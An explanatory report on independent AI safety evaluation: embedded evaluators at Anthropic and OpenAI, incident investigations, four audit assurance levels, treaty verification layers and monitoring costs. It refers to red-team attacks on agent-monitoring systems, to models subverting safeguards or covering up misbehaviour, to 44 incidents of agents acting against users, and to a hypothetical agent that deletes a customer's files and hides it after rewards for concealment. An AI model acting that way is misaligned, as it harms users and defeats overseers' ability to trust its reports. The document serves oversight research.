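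Anthropic's arrangement with METR goes furthest. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* relays a TechCrunch report that the researchers received company laptops, office space and about as much access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic gave up its right to block METR's publications, but it can still ask METR to remove information in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture. METR may then say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

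Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carries out narrow reviews and needs permission to publish the results. Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, but its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, has other ties to it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued against such arrangements in an open letter. Their objection is reasonable, because a firm that could lose other business over a harsh report has a reason to soften it.

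OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, they can see training data, source code, intermediate versions of models and monitoring systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

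OpenAI has kept much control over the evidence that Apollo Research can gather and publish about its models. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds that OpenAI will choose which employees they may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the evidence published to support them, so readers may have to take some findings on trust. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo can explain these limits to readers.

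Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of partners but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. The published terms support this criticism, because OpenAI selects which employees the evaluators talk to, a restriction that its ordinary researchers do not face.

Evaluators also need staff to feel free to talk. Shortly before these agreements, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. One of the two also said that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, which would limit what evaluators could learn from them, whichever account of the dismissals is right.

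In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March also found several. These early results are useful because a developer's monitoring logs leave out whatever the monitoring misses, and because outsiders would not have learned these details from either company's own statements.

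All these evaluators are independent, but the developer produces and stores the records they read. An evaluator who works on site for months is harder to fool than one who receives a folder of transcripts, because a false log would have to match what the staff say and everything else the evaluator can see. But even if Larkfield gave METR's researchers desks and laptops, it could still run an undeclared training job on a cluster that none of its ordinary employees knew about.

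### Access after an incident

The Hugging Face investigators had transcripts and interviews, but they could not run the research model that accounted for most of the agents. On 28 July 2026, before that investigation, METR had set out what a full inquiry would need. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators should be able to:

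- run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations
- read complete transcripts, or rebuild the environments in which the agents acted
- interview staff
- search the training data automatically, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred in training

METR's approach combines records with tests. Suppose that Larkfield's agent deletes a customer's files and then hides the deletion. The transcript might show what the agent did and how it reasoned, but not whether it would do the same to another customer. Running the model in 500 similar situations could show that. A search of the training data might then reveal that graders had rewarded agents for hiding failed steps. To find out whether those rewards caused the behaviour, METR would ideally have the developer train the model again without them, which is expensive.

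A full inquiry could take weeks or months, so METR also sees a place for narrower first reports that establish the basic facts quickly. The proposal has no legal force, but there could be many incidents to investigate. METR's Frontier Risk Report in May had documented 44 in which agents from the main developers acted against their users' intentions.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers can learn little from an audit's conclusion unless they know what the auditors could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels that can be used to state this. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

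| Level | Access and duration | What auditors could still miss | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Outside access to several versions of one system, with some documents, for a few weeks or months | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of training logs, records of how computing was allocated, and interviews, for months | Undisclosed training runs and problems in areas they didn't sample | $1 million or more |
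| 3, high | Full access and continuous monitoring, for years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, hardware attestation and unannounced inspections, continuously | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

The levels match Larkfield's claims quite well. At level 2, auditors would use statistical signatures to check claim A, that the model they tested was the one in use. They would need level 3, where accounting covers all the company's computing, to establish claim C, that no undeclared training took place. Brundage and colleagues thought in January that level 3 might be possible by early 2027 if investment began soon. METR's position at Anthropic has some features of level 3, but that level also requires authority to examine any system or decision, and an oversight body that receives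 the unredacted reports.

Auditors would state the conditions each conclusion depends on, and the conclusion would lapse when a condition changed. If Larkfield loosened its safety filter in May, the March result would not count until someone reviewed the change. This would make an audit much more informative to the hospital in June, but the approach needs automatic monitoring of the live service, and there is no agreement yet on how large a change should trigger a review.

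Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors already do. The rule matters because a company can withhold some records more easily than it can forge them. Under this rule, Larkfield would no longer gain by losing logs that reflected badly on it.

### Agreements between rival states

A state that suspects a rival of violating an AI agreement cannot sue it or send in an outside evaluator such as METR. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for such agreements. Each layer, if fully developed, could in principle verify compliance by itself, so the agreement need not fail if one layer does.

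| Layer | How it would work | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips keep traces of their work for confidential analysis | Some features are commonplace, but not secure enough against a state |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Simple taps exist; a device that rivals would both trust does not |
| Sensors | Power use and similar measurements show whether declared jobs account for all the computing | Meters exist; reliable predictions of a job's power use do not |
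| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | States already do this |

The taps in this scheme copy traffic between the chips, so unlike Cankaya's taps on the outside links, they could reveal training that sends no data out of the building.

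How well the last three layers work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose a hidden project needs 50 people and each has a 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. If the state selects staff carefully enough to reduce each person's chance to 0.2 per cent, the chance of at least one report falls to about 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why whistleblowing could work much better against a company than against a state that can screen, watch and punish the people involved.

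The layers are also not completely separate, because the taps and the sensors would both send their data to small trusted computing clusters for analysis. A state that sabotaged a shared cluster could defeat both layers at once.

The Oxford estimate by Harack, Trager and colleagues, about five years of serious effort, looks more realistic for hostile states than late 2027. Brundage and colleagues thought their top level, "treaty-grade", was possible by that date. Baker and colleagues list unfinished basic research, including how to check that a manufactured chip matches its published design and how to detect code written to fool a partial rerun. Replacing the old hardware would also take years. A cooperative company that installs the equipment itself may be able to meet the 2027 date.

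While that work continues, an agreement could begin with the layers that depend on people. Baker and colleagues suggest that it could also treat a refusal to cooperate as a breach in itself, on the model of nuclear non-proliferation. Even perfect verification would show only that a state had followed the technical rule. If the rule capped the number of training operations and a dangerous model needed fewer, a state could train that model and still pass every check.

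### What providers already offer

Ansari's taxonomy, published in September 2026, covers 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting the use of models after training. For 15 of them, at least one major provider already has the underlying technology in production. These 15 include basic parts of what a regulator would want. However, the count measures only whether the technology is available, not whether it is secure or complete enough for governance. For example, companies widely sell attestation, but it often leaves out the model.

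Ansari rated the 20 mechanisms against documentation from four vendors. A second rater independently rated seven of them, giving the same score on five and differing by one point on the other two. This is reasonable agreement for such a small sample.

The ratings depend on who is trying to cheat. Ansari separates the developer, the deployer, the user, and anyone who retrains or adapts the model, and considers three levels of capability for each. The mechanisms work when the deployer cooperates and the user has low or moderate skill, but none is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Someone who can fine-tune the model can also remove restrictions built into it, although controls on the surrounding platform may still work.

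Cloud providers could check customers' identities and keep records of what those customers run. This is practical for a few large customers who book thousands of chips for months, but harder when millions of small requests arrive automatically. It also does not cover anything people run on their own machines.

### Secrets and security

Developers legitimately worry that auditors will leak trade secrets. Several companies may share the same few auditors, who could accidentally pass on what they learn. METR (2026) uses internal barriers to protect business information, such as training methods and release dates, and data from private models. In 2026 attackers stole a METR key for using public models and later probed METR's public systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

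Auditors could partly protect confidential records by working like the "clean teams" that buyers use in company takeovers, which examine such records but take no part in decisions where the knowledge would give an unfair advantage. They could work on the company's premises, with each person seeing only part of the material. Sealed evaluation facilities would go further by releasing little more than a pass or a fail. As a step towards this, Anthropic and AISI have tried evaluations on H100 chips in isolated environments that protect both the model and the test, but only with small systems that were not in commercial use.

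Users have more to lose than developers, because logs of an AI service contain their medical questions, legal problems and private messages. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring training runs. A verifier might need only a proof attached to each response to check claim B, that a safety filter ran on every request. Someone may have to read the customer's request to check claim D, that the agent did only what it reported. Requiring full logs for both claims would expose many people's private information for little benefit.

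Monitoring equipment can also create new weaknesses. A tap that copies all of Larkfield's traffic, or a store that holds years of it, would attract thieves and foreign intelligence services. In its October post warning that AI systems could cover up misbehaviour, METR recommends treating monitoring tools as security-critical infrastructure. This is sensible, and it means that the cost of securing these tools has to be counted as part of the cost of monitoring.

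### Cost and control

If Larkfield's 10,000 chips and their servers cost $400 million, Cankaya's limit of 10 per cent for monitoring hardware comes to $40 million, and the ideal of 1 per cent to $4 million. A level 3 audit would cost several million dollars a year. Larkfield could probably afford this, but a university laboratory with 50 chips could not. Baker and colleagues' scheme would exempt such small users because it covers only very large jobs.

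Equipment may cost less than staff time and delays. Engineers must answer auditors' questions, and a company that has to wait for a review before changing a filter may release its products later than a rival that doesn't.

The strongest objection to monitoring is that it gives power to whoever runs it. A government with a live view of every large computing job could favour certain companies, steal their ideas or watch its critics. To reduce this risk, Baker and colleagues propose requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They are especially wary of mechanisms that both check compliance and enforce it. A device that can switch off a rival's chips gives its operator far more leverage than one that can only report a mismatch.

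Leaving control with the developers also has a drawback, because at present they choose most of their evaluators, set the terms of access and sometimes pay them. Brundage and colleagues propose putting auditors under a non-profit body that could withdraw their accreditation, with government-approved standards. At level 3, funding for the audit would have to come from someone other than the company being audited. A developer could still dispute a finding but could no longer replace the auditor with a more agreeable one.
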